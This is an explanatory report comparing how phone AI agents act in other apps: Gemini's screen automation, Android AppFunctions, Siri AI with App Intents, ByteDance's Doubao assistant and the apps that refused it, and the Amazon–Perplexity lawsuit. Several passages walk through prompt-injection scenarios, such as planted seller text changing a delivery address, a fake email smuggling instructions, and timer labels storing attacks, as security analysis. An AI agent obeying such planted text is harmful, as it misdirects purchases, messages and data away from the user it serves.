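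In its security post, Google also describes more private ways of processing data, including in protected areas on the phone and in its data centres. It mentions them for Magic Cue, a feature that offers suggestions based on what the user is doing, but doesn't promise the same for the screenshots that Gemini takes while operating an app. Google advises people who use screen automation to avoid tasks that involve sensitive information, and to type passwords and card numbers directly into the app instead of the chat.

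### After the chat closes and the phone locks

Gemini can continue a task in the background after the user closes the chat, and a notification remains so the user can return. For example, a user could give Gemini a grocery list, close it, and answer messages while it fills the cart.

A user and an agent can't comfortably use the same grocery app at the same time. 9to5Google found the text of a warning for people who open an app that an agent is operating. According to the text, they can stop the task and open the app, but they may lose the progress made so far.

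Google still holds the user responsible for whatever Gemini does and asks them to supervise it closely. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* (2026) called this counterproductive for a feature meant to spare people routine work. The criticism is fair, because a user who watches the virtual display throughout can't attend to anything else or, in practice, use the phone for anything else.

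The lock screen is the harder case because an unattended phone soon locks itself. Android Authority found an option in the 2025 code that lets an assistant keep the virtual display unlocked and interactive while the phone is locked. The user must unlock the phone before the session starts. A thief with a locked phone therefore could not start an order, but an order already under way could continue with the grocery app open and signed in.

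It is unclear whether the current public version of Gemini can work on a locked phone. Google's help page covers closing the chat but not locking the phone. In late July, Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reported on unreleased text for screen automation that works "even if the screen is locked", which the user would have to authorize with a PIN. The text mentions pairing an app with a device and has separate messages for each, so Google may have had a second device in mind, such as a laptop that controls the phone. Google was still drafting this permission more than four months after the launch, which is a reason to doubt that the first version offered automation on a locked phone as a regular feature, though it doesn't rule it out.

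Without the option, a user who picks up the phone ten minutes into the grocery order may find the cart half full. With it, the cart may be ready for payment, but the user won't have seen Gemini make any of the choices. The order should still wait at the checkout. The risk is in the earlier steps, for example if Gemini fails to recognize that a tap will send the courier a message or replace the saved address.

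### One app, many authors

Chrome's defences separate websites by origin, while Computer Control separates apps. Suppose a product description in the grocery app contains a planted instruction to open the user's email and copy the latest messages. In Chrome, a model has to judge whether the webmail site is relevant to the errand. A Computer Control session covers only the apps named at the start, and any request the assistant makes to Android to launch another app fails. This rule is fixed, so the wording of the planted instruction makes no difference.

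An app can also open another app by itself, for example when the agent taps a link. Ramin's *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, an early change to Android's source code, contains three versions of the rule for such cases. The strict version allows only the named apps on the virtual display. The relaxed version also allows software that has no icon for the user to tap, presumably because apps rely on it for jobs like signing in. The third version allows nearly everything. Google's promise that Gemini can reach only limited apps and "not the rest of your device" fits the strict or the relaxed version, but Google hasn't said which one phones use.

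All three versions bar the Android component that shows permission prompts from the virtual display. If released phones still follow this rule, a prompt like the alarm app's microphone request in *"Allow" to Achieve* can't open there, and the agent can't answer it.

The boundary does not separate content from different sources within a single app. The grocery app shows text from the shop, outside sellers, reviewers and the courier, and all of it reaches Gemini in the same screenshots. Chrome can at least withhold a frame that comes from another site, but a screenshot has no record of who supplied which part.

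Google says a malicious instruction might, for example, make Gemini place an order without confirmation, change the delivery address, or send messages through an app's chat. All three could happen within the grocery app. If a seller's description persuades Gemini to replace the user's address, Android's permission won't prevent the change, because both the assistant and the app are approved. The remaining protections are the confirmation that Gemini aims to request before changing such details and, after that, the user checking the address before paying.

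Chrome has read-only origins, which its agent can read but not act on. Google describes no equivalent for Computer Control, where the agent can operate any app in the session. Text in one app could therefore influence what the agent types in another. For example, if a user has the agent compare prices in three grocery apps, a seller's text in the first could affect the order in the third.

This becomes more pressing as Google's list grows. Much of the text in a taxi app comes from the company that runs it, whereas other people write most of the text in Outlook, Teams and Slack, which are all on the November list. Anybody can send an email, so if Google turns on automation in Outlook, Gemini will be reading messages from strangers in an app where it can also write and send messages.

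Google wrote in *Android's Agentic Future* that it was adding safeguards to Android against prompt injection, similar to those in auto browse. It doesn't appear to have published an account of them as detailed as Parker's description of Chrome. A counterpart to Chrome's critic would help with the changed address, since sending the groceries to a stranger doesn't match the user's request.

### Screens that apps mark as secure

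Android lets an app mark a screen as secure, which keeps it out of screenshots and off displays that the system doesn't consider secure. Banking apps use this to protect account details, and some video apps use it to prevent copying. A secure screen should in principle appear blank to an agent that depends on screenshots.

Google's guide to Computer Control doesn't mention secure screens. The best available clue is Ramin's code, which creates the virtual display as "trusted" but doesn't visibly give it the separate label "secure". Trusted status alone doesn't let a display show protected content. If the released version works the same way, Gemini gets an empty picture whenever an app shows a secure screen, and has to guess or hand control to the user. But the code is early, and Google could have added the label elsewhere or later.

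If secure screens stay blank to Gemini, app developers have a defence that doesn't depend on its judgment. A grocery company could mark the page with the saved cards as secure and leave the rest of its app open to automation. The user could still pay, because Google's notification opens the app on the phone's ordinary screen, where secure pages appear as usual. If Gemini can see secure pages despite the marking, the images that Google processes and its reviewers examine might include pages that ordinary screenshots can't capture.

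### Work phones

Employers get a firmer rule than app developers. According to Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*, agents can't automate apps inside a work profile at all. Many people who use their own phone for work have this profile, an employer-managed section of the phone with its own copies of apps.

On company-owned phones, administrators can also disable automation entirely, including in the employee's personal section if there is one. They do this with an existing policy for streaming apps to nearby devices, which uses the technology Computer Control grew out of. Google doesn't list this option for employee-owned phones, where the personal section is up to the owner. Gemini's screen automation is also unavailable to anyone signed in with a work or school account.

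The block covers only the work profile, so it doesn't protect company email that an employee reads in a personal copy of Outlook outside that profile. Gemini can't operate Outlook yet. Once it can, it will have access to that email unless the employer owns the phone and has switched automation off.

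## Functions that apps offer to assistants on Android and iPhone

App developers can declare functions for an assistant to call, so that it doesn't have to tap through the app's screens. They do this with AppFunctions on Android and App Intents on iPhone. A grocery app might have a function called "create order" that takes a list of products, a quantity for each and a delivery time. To order milk, the assistant fills in those inputs, and the app's own code places the order. Each input accepts only one type of value, so a product name can't end up where a quantity belongs.

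### From declaration to call on Android

Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a user who wants the ingredients of a noodle recipe, which Lisa sent by email, on their shopping list. The task needs two apps and goes through four stages:

1. Declaration. The developer of the shopping-list app marks a function, addItemsToShoppingList, as available to assistants, and describes in plain English what it does and what its input means. The email app's developer does the same for searchEmails, which takes a search phrase.
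2. Indexing. A Google library produces a file that lists each app's functions, and Android adds them to an index on the phone.
3. Discovery. The assistant searches the index and reads the descriptions to find functions that suit the request.
4. Execution. The assistant calls searchEmails with "Lisa noodle recipe", picks the ingredients out of the results, and passes them to addItemsToShoppingList. That function returns the updated list.

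A language model still chooses the functions and fills in the inputs, but ordinary code carries out the action, and the developer can add checks to that code. Google's sample code for a task app returns an error if the assistant tries to create a task with neither a title nor any content. A grocery app could refuse an order for 200 cartons of milk in the same way.

AppFunctions needs Android 16 or later, and Google still labels it a beta. Android can wake an app to run a function, so the user doesn't have to open the app first.

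### Who may call the functions

Any developer can declare functions, but calling another app's functions requires EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS, a privileged permission that Android grants only to authorized system assistants. A start-up's assistant in the Play Store can therefore call only the functions in its own app.

Android also checks the calling app against a list of allowed agents, according to aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a chapter of an online book about Android's source code. utzcoz analyzed the same code and found that each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, as do the entries in Google's list of apps for screen automation.

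Android's code stores a separate access decision for each pair of assistant and app. A phone can come with some pairs already approved, but a user's refusal overrides that approval. A feature switch controls this part of the code, so some phones with Android 16 may not offer the choice. Employers can also block function calls.

App developers can't easily choose which assistants use their functions. Android used to give the app the name of the calling assistant, but from the release codenamed Cinnamon Bun it passes an empty name, according to Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions*. A developer who declares a function therefore agrees to what it does, but can't accept calls from Gemini while refusing them from another assistant on the list.

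For Gemini to use a function that an app declares, the developer has to apply to a preview programme and submit the app to Google. Until the connection is published, it works only for named testers. In February, *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) presented an early example in which Gemini fetches pictures of the user's cat from Samsung's Gallery app. In May, *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* (McCullough, 2026) reported that AppFunctions supported uses of 25 apps and that Google was testing messages and voice calls with the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk. Google's list for screen automation is much longer, with 114 entries in November, probably in large part because screen automation requires nothing from developers.

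### What Siri can do in other apps

In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant that can search the user's messages, emails and photos and take actions in apps. It had reached users by 26 October, when Apple added more languages. Siri AI's models come from a collaboration with Google and draw on Gemini, but it works in other apps quite differently from Google's assistant.

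With App Intents, a developer describes the app's content, such as messages and contacts, and the actions that the app can perform on it. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* demonstrates this with a sample messaging app called UnicornChat. The presenter tells Siri to send a contact called Glow a message asking for film recommendations. Siri finds the contact, fills in the recipient and the text, and calls the app's function for sending messages, which sends the message without the app opening.

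An Android developer can create a new function and describe it in words. Siri AI can only perform actions that match one of Apple's schemas, templates for common actions such as sending a message or deleting a photo. Other actions can appear in search or in Apple's Shortcuts app, and Siri can run them if the developer has registered a phrase for the user to say.

The schemas don't cover many everyday errands. In the *Apple Intelligence Group Lab*, a question session for developers, Apple (2026) recommended a general search schema for shopping and food-ordering apps. With this schema, if a user asks Siri to order a bicycle from a marketplace app, Siri opens the app's search results and the user continues the order from there. Gemini, by comparison, can take a grocery order as far as the checkout. A developer in the session also pointed out that there was no schema for finance.

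Apple's engineers defended the fixed schemas as a way to make Siri behave consistently across apps and languages, and to build in safeguards such as a confirmation before sending money. According to a developer's post in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's forum, the engineers stressed that Siri can still find app content that fits no schema. For a request such as "forward this message", Siri relies on labels that the developer has attached to items on the screen.

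### Websites and other apps' buttons

Siri AI uses the web to answer questions, such as when the next solar eclipse will happen. Apple's announcements don't describe it filling in forms or buying anything on a website. Manic (2026) draws the same contrast in *Chrome Auto-Browse Acts On Your Website, Apple's Siri AI Only Reads It*.

Apple has an agent that acts on websites, but it only changes passwords. Apple (2026) announced in June that, with new Apple Intelligence features, the Passwords app can replace weak and compromised passwords after a single tap from the user. The app uses Safari to sign in to each eligible site and change the password. A new Safari feature also watches a page for a price drop or a restocked product and notifies the user, who has to make the purchase.

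Apple's documents also describe no counterpart to Android's Computer Control, so neither Siri nor any other assistant appears able to carry out a task by tapping through another app's screens. When a developer asked whether an app could run actions in other apps, Apple's engineers answered that apps offer their actions only to the system, and that Apple's software coordinates them. The closest iPhone feature to Computer Control is Voice Control, an accessibility feature that lets people operate the phone by speaking. With Apple Intelligence, they can describe a button instead of memorizing its label. But Voice Control is not an agent as this report uses the term, because the user directs each step.

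Apple's control over access is disputed in the European Union, where Siri AI isn't available on iPhones or iPads. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a law that requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors. Apple argues that regulators would make it give every rival assistant the same access as Siri, including the ability to read messages, make purchases and act in installed apps, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. It proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals would reach the same functions, but says the European Commission rejected this. A Commission spokesman quoted in eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute* replied that the decision was Apple's alone and that nothing in the law prohibits the launch.

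### The same request by different routes

Gemini would need only two function calls to add the ingredients from Lisa's noodle recipe to the shopping list. With screen automation, it would have to open the email app, where the inbox also shows mail from other people, search for the recipe, scroll through it, and then type the ingredients into the shopping list. Both apps would also have to be on Google's list of apps for screen automation.

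| | Screen automation | AppFunctions | Siri AI with App Intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant sees | Screenshots of whatever the app displays | What the function returns | What the function returns, and content that the developer has indexed or labeled |
| Who decides what is possible | Google, through its list of apps | The developer, through the functions, and Google, through its list of assistants | Apple, through its schemas, and the developer |
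| What the system can check before an action | Whether the app is part of the session | The caller's rights, and the function's name and inputs | The same, plus the risk that Apple assigns to the schema |
| If the app offers no functions | It works anyway, if the app is on Google's list | Gemini may use screen automation instead | The user does the task in the app |

Functions help most by letting the system check an action before it runs. Unlike a tap, a call to a function for deleting photos identifies the action in advance. Apple's developer talk *Secure your app* describes how Siri's system uses this information. Every schema includes data about the action's side effects, such as destroying data, sending it out or changing something shared with other people. Before an action runs, a separate component uses this data and the current situation to assess the risk, and asks the user to confirm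 if the risk is high. If the user declines, the app never receives the call.

Apple doesn't explain how high the risk has to be to require confirmation. But that decision no longer rests entirely with the model that chose the action, which an attacker may have misled. The checks that utzcoz lists for AppFunctions cover whether the assistant may call the function and whether the function is switched on, but not the consequences of the call. On Android, a confirmation therefore still depends on the assistant or the app.

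Apple also has a clearer rule for locked phones. People can talk to Siri from the lock screen, and each schema determines whether they must unlock the phone before the action runs. Developers can make this requirement stricter, but if they try to loosen it, they get an error when they build the app.

Functions may also give Android developers a way to limit Gemini. Google says that screen automation doesn't work on connected apps, and an app becomes a connected app when it publishes its functions through the preview programme. If Google applies the rule to these apps, a grocery company could prevent Gemini from operating its other screens by offering a function for adding products to the cart.

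A function call has no screen for the user to watch, though. Screen automation is slow enough that a user can open the live view and stop it halfway, whereas Siri sends Glow's message in one step. Android keeps a seven-day history of function calls, showing which assistant called which app, when, for how long, and whether the user had just asked for the call or had scheduled it. The fields that aospbooks and utzcoz list don't include the function's name or inputs, so a user could learn that Gemini called the grocery app at six o'clock but not what it ordered, unless the assistant supplied the optional link back to the conversation.

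### Planted text and valid mistakes

The functions an app offers limit what an attacker can achieve by planting instructions for an assistant to read. If a grocery app has no function for changing the delivery address, the attacker can't change it through the app's functions, however persuasive the planted text is.

The text that a function returns can contain a prompt injection. Anybody can send the user an email with a noodle recipe, sign it "Lisa" and hide instructions in the recipe. The search function then passes those instructions to the model with the rest of the message. Apple's talk describes two possible results. In data poisoning, the assistant takes the right action with the wrong inputs, such as sending the attacker a message meant for the user's mother. In action poisoning, it takes a different action altogether. For example, when the user asks for a summary of an email, the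 assistant might instead open the attacker's web page, with the text of the email added to the URL.

Even a harmless function can store an attack for later. Apple gives the example of a kitchen timer with an optional label. A planted instruction could make the assistant write further instructions into the label, and the model would read them the next time the user asks which timers are running. Apple's system therefore sometimes requires confirmation for timers. Apple's engineers describe prompt injection as an unsolved research problem and recommend fixed rules, such as confirmations, as the baseline.

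On Android, an attack could reach more apps through functions than through screen automation. A screen automation session is limited to the apps named for that task, whereas access to functions doesn't change with the task. If Gemini can use the functions of a messaging app, an instruction in the email supposedly from Lisa could lead it to send a message, even though the user's request involved only email and a shopping list. Gemini's own defences would have to detect the mismatch.

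A call can go wrong even without an attacker. In another of Google's examples, a user asks the assistant to add their mother's birthday party to the calendar for next Monday at six. If the assistant picks the wrong Monday, the calendar app still accepts the event because the date is valid. The app returns the new event so that the assistant can check it, but an assistant that misunderstood "next Monday" will see the date it expected.

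## ByteDance's Doubao phone and the apps that refused it

An app that declares functions for an assistant has agreed to work with it, but in China, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built an agent that operated other companies' apps without those companies' permission. Some of the apps began logging out the phone's owners within days, and by October 2026 more than 150 had formally refused the agent access.

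### A phone that operated its rivals' apps

ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE launched the Nubia M153 on 1 December 2025 as an engineering prototype with the Doubao Phone Assistant, which is named after ByteDance's AI model. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and sold out at once. The companies offered it only to developers and industry professionals, according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025).

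Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025) describes a demonstration video in which the assistant compared prices in several shopping apps and booked a restaurant. It could operate Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, which compete with ByteDance's own online shopping business. A user could say "compare prices on every platform and order it for me". HK01's *豆包AI手機遭微信阿里限制？* describes how the assistant then searched each app for the product, collected coupons and chose the cheapest offer, leaving the payment to the user.

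The assistant could do this because the phone's software gave it a privileged permission called INJECT_EVENTS. Unlike Computer Control, which confines an assistant to named apps, this permission lets software send touches and key presses to any app, and the app receives them as if a person had made them. INJECT_EVENTS covers only input, though press reports often say it also lets the assistant read the screen. The Doubao assistant could capture the screen too, but Android protects that ability separately.

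For this access ByteDance needed a manufacturer's help, and most of those it approached declined, partly because they wanted to develop their own assistants.

### The blocks of December

By 4 December, owners of the M153 were reporting that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged them out when the assistant tried to run it. They saw an error message about an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank showed messages asking customers to turn off the assistant before continuing. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and its payment affiliate Alipay soon restricted the phone too.

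WeChat denied taking any deliberate action and suggested that the assistant had triggered WeChat's existing security controls. ByteDance denied hacking anything. Li and colleagues report that the company acknowledged INJECT_EVENTS is a system-level permission but said the assistant used it only with the user's explicit consent, and never for payments or identity checks.

ByteDance nevertheless switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. It then limited what the assistant could do in financial apps and games, and stopped it from collecting the rewards that apps offer their users. The company presented the limits as a temporary adjustment to let the industry catch up with the technology.

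The dispute then shifted from the agent's taps to its screenshots. In *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026), an industry expert explains that the phone uploads an image of the screen to ByteDance's cloud for each step of a task that needs planning. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, called this practice "extremely unsafe, irresponsible" at the company's annual staff meeting on 26 January, according to 世界新聞網's *騰訊、字節交火…馬化騰稱旗幟鮮明反對豆包手機操作模式*. The Doubao team replied that it encrypts the images in transit, doesn't store them and doesn't train its models on them.

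### Why a bank can't tell who tapped

A banking app receives touches from Android, along with some information about the device, and has to use these to determine whether its customer is the one operating the phone. Sacks reports that the banks could not distinguish the Doubao agent's actions from the user's.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to send this month's rent to the landlord. The banking app receives a tap on "transfer", a name, an amount and a tap on "continue". It would receive the same sequence from the customer, or from malware that had taken control of the phone. The bank can look for signs of automation, such as unnaturally regular timing, but these don't show whether the customer asked for the transfer. Blocking all automated taps would stop the agent as well as the malware. To block malware but allow the agent, the bank would need some proof of the agent's identity that malware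 couldn't copy.

This also weakens the bank's evidence in a dispute. Normally, the bank can support its claim that the customer agreed with a record that the right phone logged in with the right password and someone pressed "confirm". Once software can press the button, the record shows only that the press came from that phone. The customer can say that the agent misunderstood, and the bank has little evidence to contradict them.

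A PIN or face scan at the end restores part of the proof, since the customer has to be there. But if the agent filled in the form and picked the wrong contact, and the customer confirmed without reading the name, the bank has good evidence that the customer agreed to a transfer they never wanted.

FintecDaily's *豆包手机想替你管钱，多家银行说“不”* (2026) quotes an official at a city bank in eastern China that refused the agent. The official was worried about the money, unclear liability and leaks from screenshots that accidentally capture private messages and notifications. The official suggested requiring a second check whenever the system detects a simulated tap on a payment button. Detecting such a tap would be hard for the bank, for the reasons above, but easier for the phone, because its own software created the tap.

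Security controls can also make the opposite mistake. On 24 September 2026, owners of ByteDance's second phone reported that Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* was logging them out because of an abnormal device environment. A reporter cited in 世界新聞網's *搭載豆包手機助手 NaviX Ultra玩「王者榮耀」遭無預警封號 官方致歉* installed the game and played briefly with the phone-operating feature off. The game banned the account for one minute for using a "third-party assistance tool". ByteDance said the assistant had done nothing in Tencent's games. Tencent's customer service said it was investigating and wouldn't fully explain how its detection works. The cause was still unconfirmed in mid-October, but if the reporter's account is right, the game reacted to something about the phone rather than to an agent's taps.

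### A protocol for saying no

ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September, and the Nubia NaviX Ultra, the first phone to carry it, went on sale two days later. The assistant's ability to operate other apps was still in beta. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) includes the company's example, in which a user says "Book me a car to the office" and the assistant confirms the usual address, selects a type of car and starts the order.

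The phone has a dedicated AI key with a fingerprint reader. Once the reader recognizes the owner, the assistant can begin a task without a separate unlocking step, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】豆包手機助手發布消費者版本，首款新機9月16日發售*. The fingerprint check makes it harder for a stranger to start a task, but it doesn't help the bank, because it happens before the banking app opens and doesn't cover the agent's later choices.

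The new version introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules that developers can use to tell the assistant what it may do in their apps. Hsiao (2026) describes this change in approach in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*.

A developer can refuse automation for a whole app, for particular pages or for particular actions. The actions it can forbid include reading sensitive pages, simulated typing, changing settings, and publishing or deleting content, according to 萬's *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*. A shopping app could let the agent search for a kettle but keep it out of the order history. Developers who don't want to set this up themselves can fill in a form or send an email, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days.

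For the first 30 days, ByteDance treated a developer's silence as a refusal. Since 14 October it has treated silence as permission, and is gradually opening apps whose developers haven't refused, according to the apps' level of risk. A small company that has never heard of SAEP may therefore find an agent using its app, though it can still refuse later.

### Who refused

When the 30 days ended, ByteDance published a list of the apps that had refused, which it updates every Wednesday. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) counted 151 apps, including 65 from Tencent's ecosystem, 23 from Alibaba's, 14 from the video company Kuaishou and 11 from the delivery company Meituan. Other outlets counted 155. The rest included apps from Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, China Merchants Bank and the three big telecom operators, as well as the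 AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi.

Owners can still install apps that refused the Doubao agent, such as WeChat and Taobao, and use them by hand (吕, 2026, *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*). But an agent that can't open Taobao, Pinduoduo or Meituan can't do much of the price comparison that ByteDance advertised in 2025.

A week later the list had grown to 166 apps, 22 of them new. One of the new names was the ride-hailing app Didi, so ordering the car to the office now requires a different app. The total rose by fewer than 22 because ByteDance stopped listing financial apps individually. According to 凤凰网's *豆包手机助手拒绝清单增至166款，金融类应用改直接限制操作能力* (2026), ByteDance now restricts the agent in financial apps whether or not the app's company has objected. 联合早报's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* lists banks, trusts, payment services, internet finance and credit among the apps affected.

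Under SAEP, ByteDance decides how risky an app is and enforces the refusals, so a developer has to trust a company that may be a competitor. A refusal applies only to ByteDance's assistant, so a developer who wants to keep out other agents has to deal with each one separately. It is also unclear how far a refusal covers reading, since the assistant can answer questions about whatever is on the screen without automated taps. A bank that has refused automation might reasonably expect the assistant not to read its pages either, but the published rule concerns operating the app.

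### Is the user's permission enough?

ByteDance's best argument is that the agent does nothing that its user couldn't do. Anyone may open three shopping apps and compare prices without asking the shops first. The user owns the phone, holds the accounts and gives the instruction. On this view, which Sacks sets out as one side of the debate, the user's consent is enough, and the agent doesn't need the app's permission too. The agent also returns control to the user for payments and identity checks, where a mistake would do the most harm.

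The argument is convincing for tasks such as comparing kettles. Early users found that the assistant stopped before payment, and the incidents reported in the press involved logouts, warnings and exposed information, not stolen money.

A pause before payment does not protect information the agent has already read. In a video that spread on Chinese social media and later disappeared, a user found their bank balance visible on other devices where they were logged in to Doubao. The app may have copied the conversation, including the answer about the balance, to those devices. If so, ByteDance could still have kept its promise not to store screenshots, but the user had authorized a task on one phone and found the result on other devices. The user also cannot consent on behalf of friends whose messages appear on the screen.

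The user's permission also doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong. A mistaken tap in a shopping app usually puts the wrong item in the cart, while a bank transfer or a share sale may be impossible to reverse. Wang Pengbo, a financial analyst quoted in FintecDaily, argues that banks have no established way to divide liability for an outside agent's actions, and that refusing the agent is a rational way to protect customers' money. ByteDance largely conceded this by restricting all financial apps, although 凤凰网 notes that regulatory concerns may have played a part.

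Game companies have a good argument for refusing the agent, based on their terms of service. Tencent forbids unauthorized third-party software in its games because letting a program play for its owner is cheating. An agent that can tap anywhere is technically close to such a program, whatever its developer intends.

### Security or traffic

The security argument doesn't explain the whole list. The October additions include the fitness app Keep, the audio app Ximalaya and the video service Mango TV, where a wrong tap would rarely do lasting damage. Their developers could have used SAEP's finer settings to block only the payment or account pages, but many companies refused all access.

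Critics of the refusals suspect that the companies are protecting their traffic. 萬 explains that a shopping platform decides which products appear first, and sellers pay for a good position. If an agent searches the platform and picks a kettle by price and specification, the shopper never sees the paid positions. The platform still handles the order and delivery, but it loses influence over the choice, and sellers may start to wonder whether to pay the agent's developer instead. That developer would be ByteDance, which sells advertising and runs its own shopping business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said at a forum in Beijing that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake".

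The behaviour of the largest refusers, Tencent and Alibaba, supports the critics, because neither company objects to agents in general. According to 聯合新聞網's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*, WeChat began opening its built-in mini-programs to AI agents in June, with JD.com, Meituan and Didi among the first testers, and Tencent is working with phone makers such as Honor to let their assistants use some WeChat functions with authorization. Alibaba's own assistant, Qwen, shops on Taobao and books travel through Alibaba's other services. The refusal list also includes DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, which are AI apps that compete with Doubao for the same users.

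Tencent has raised privacy concerns about competitors before. Caixin Global reports that Tencent complained to regulators in 2017 about a Huawei phone that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations, and that in 2020 it blocked links from Alibaba's and ByteDance's office apps.

But the same facts can also support the apps' position. 聯合新聞網's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」* reports that Qwen works through interfaces that the services provide, with the user's authorization and a complete log of its actions. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, has signed agreements for its STEPX Neo agent with nearly a hundred businesses, including Alipay, which refused Doubao. Such interfaces limit an agent to what the app offers, as declared functions do, and they also leave the platform in control of what the user sees.

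The refusals therefore have both security and commercial motives, and the balance varies by type of app. Banks don't depend on search advertising, and their security reasons are convincing. For shopping platforms and rival AI apps, the commercial reasons look at least as strong as the security ones. The list doesn't show which motive mattered more in any refusal, because ByteDance doesn't publish the reasons.

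### What Chinese rules require

On the day the M153 went on sale, a Chinese industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, issued guidelines on how agents should interact with apps. Under the guidelines, an agent must not imitate a user to get around an app's verification measures. The committee also aimed for "dual authorization", in which both the user and the app agree, but expected that a reliable mechanism for this would take time.

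The guidelines don't clearly prohibit what Doubao did. If the agent leaves passwords and face scans to the user, it hasn't bypassed them. But a bank that checks whether touches look human could argue that this check is also a verification measure and that INJECT_EVENTS bypasses it. SAEP comes closer to dual authorization, except that it counts an app's silence as agreement.

When Sacks wrote in March, no rule prevented other manufacturers from giving an AI assistant the same permission. Her industry contacts in Beijing had told her that regulators wanted to watch the phone in use before deciding how to intervene. An alliance of financial technology companies had published preliminary recommendations for agents in finance. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, proposed standards, possibly mandatory, under which an agent would stop and hand control back to the user when it recognized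 a high-risk action. Others suggested processing chats and photos only on the phone, or using competition law to stop Doubao from steering shoppers to ByteDance's own shops.

In October the official at the city bank was still calling for an industry standard on what agents may access, how they use data and how they warn users of risks. At about the same time, 联合早报 reported that there were no mature rules for dividing losses among the bank, the customer and the technology company.

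### Amazon against Perplexity

American courts are dealing with the same question in a lawsuit over Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts and disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Critics say the Chinese platforms have the same motive.

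In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban. The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

The decision depended on who was using Amazon's computers. To win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed them without authorization, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains the judges' reasoning: Comet shops on Amazon only when a user directs it to, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site. The judges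 added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September.

This is close to ByteDance's argument that the agent is only the user's hand. But the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws, before any trial, and they didn't order Amazon to admit agents. Some coverage overstated the ruling, including *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), which concluded that websites now face agents that no statute lets them bar.

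Amazon responded by blocking Muse, Meta's agent, from 20 September. A pop-up told shoppers that an unauthorized agent violates the conditions of use they had accepted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon thinks agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon's other objection, that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages, is more about business than security.

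The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, also based largely on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. On 1 December the judge dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may therefore be tested on the phone version of the agent. If an agent does part of its work on its developer's servers, it is harder to argue that only the user is accessing the shop.

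## Agents from other developers: accessibility services and debugging access

ByteDance could build its agent because a phone maker installed it. A developer without such a partner can't get INJECT_EVENTS or the permission for Computer Control, so they have to use accessibility services, screen recording or the debugging connection to a computer, which Android provides for other purposes.

### What the user switches on

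PokeClaw, an open-source agent app, uses an accessibility service. According to ara.so's *PokeClaw Android AI Agent* (2026), it runs Google's Gemma 4 model on the phone, reads each screen as a structured list of elements, and taps, swipes and types through the service. The user turns the service on once in Android's settings. PokeClaw can then read and operate whichever app is on the screen, including a banking app, until the user turns the service off or removes PokeClaw. By default, Gemini has to get permission for every errand, and Android limits each session to the apps named in the request.

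PokeClaw can work without a cloud model, so the screens it reads can stay on the phone, while Gemini sends its screenshots to Google. The broader permission therefore doesn't necessarily mean less privacy.

Screen recording lets an agent see the screen but not tap it, so a developer has to combine it with another tool, as Google did with the accessibility interface in the Astra demonstration. The user approves each use of screen recording. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) notes that Google's own services can reach the phone's sensors with fewer prompts. A recording of the whole screen also captures whatever appears during the task, such as a notification with a private message.

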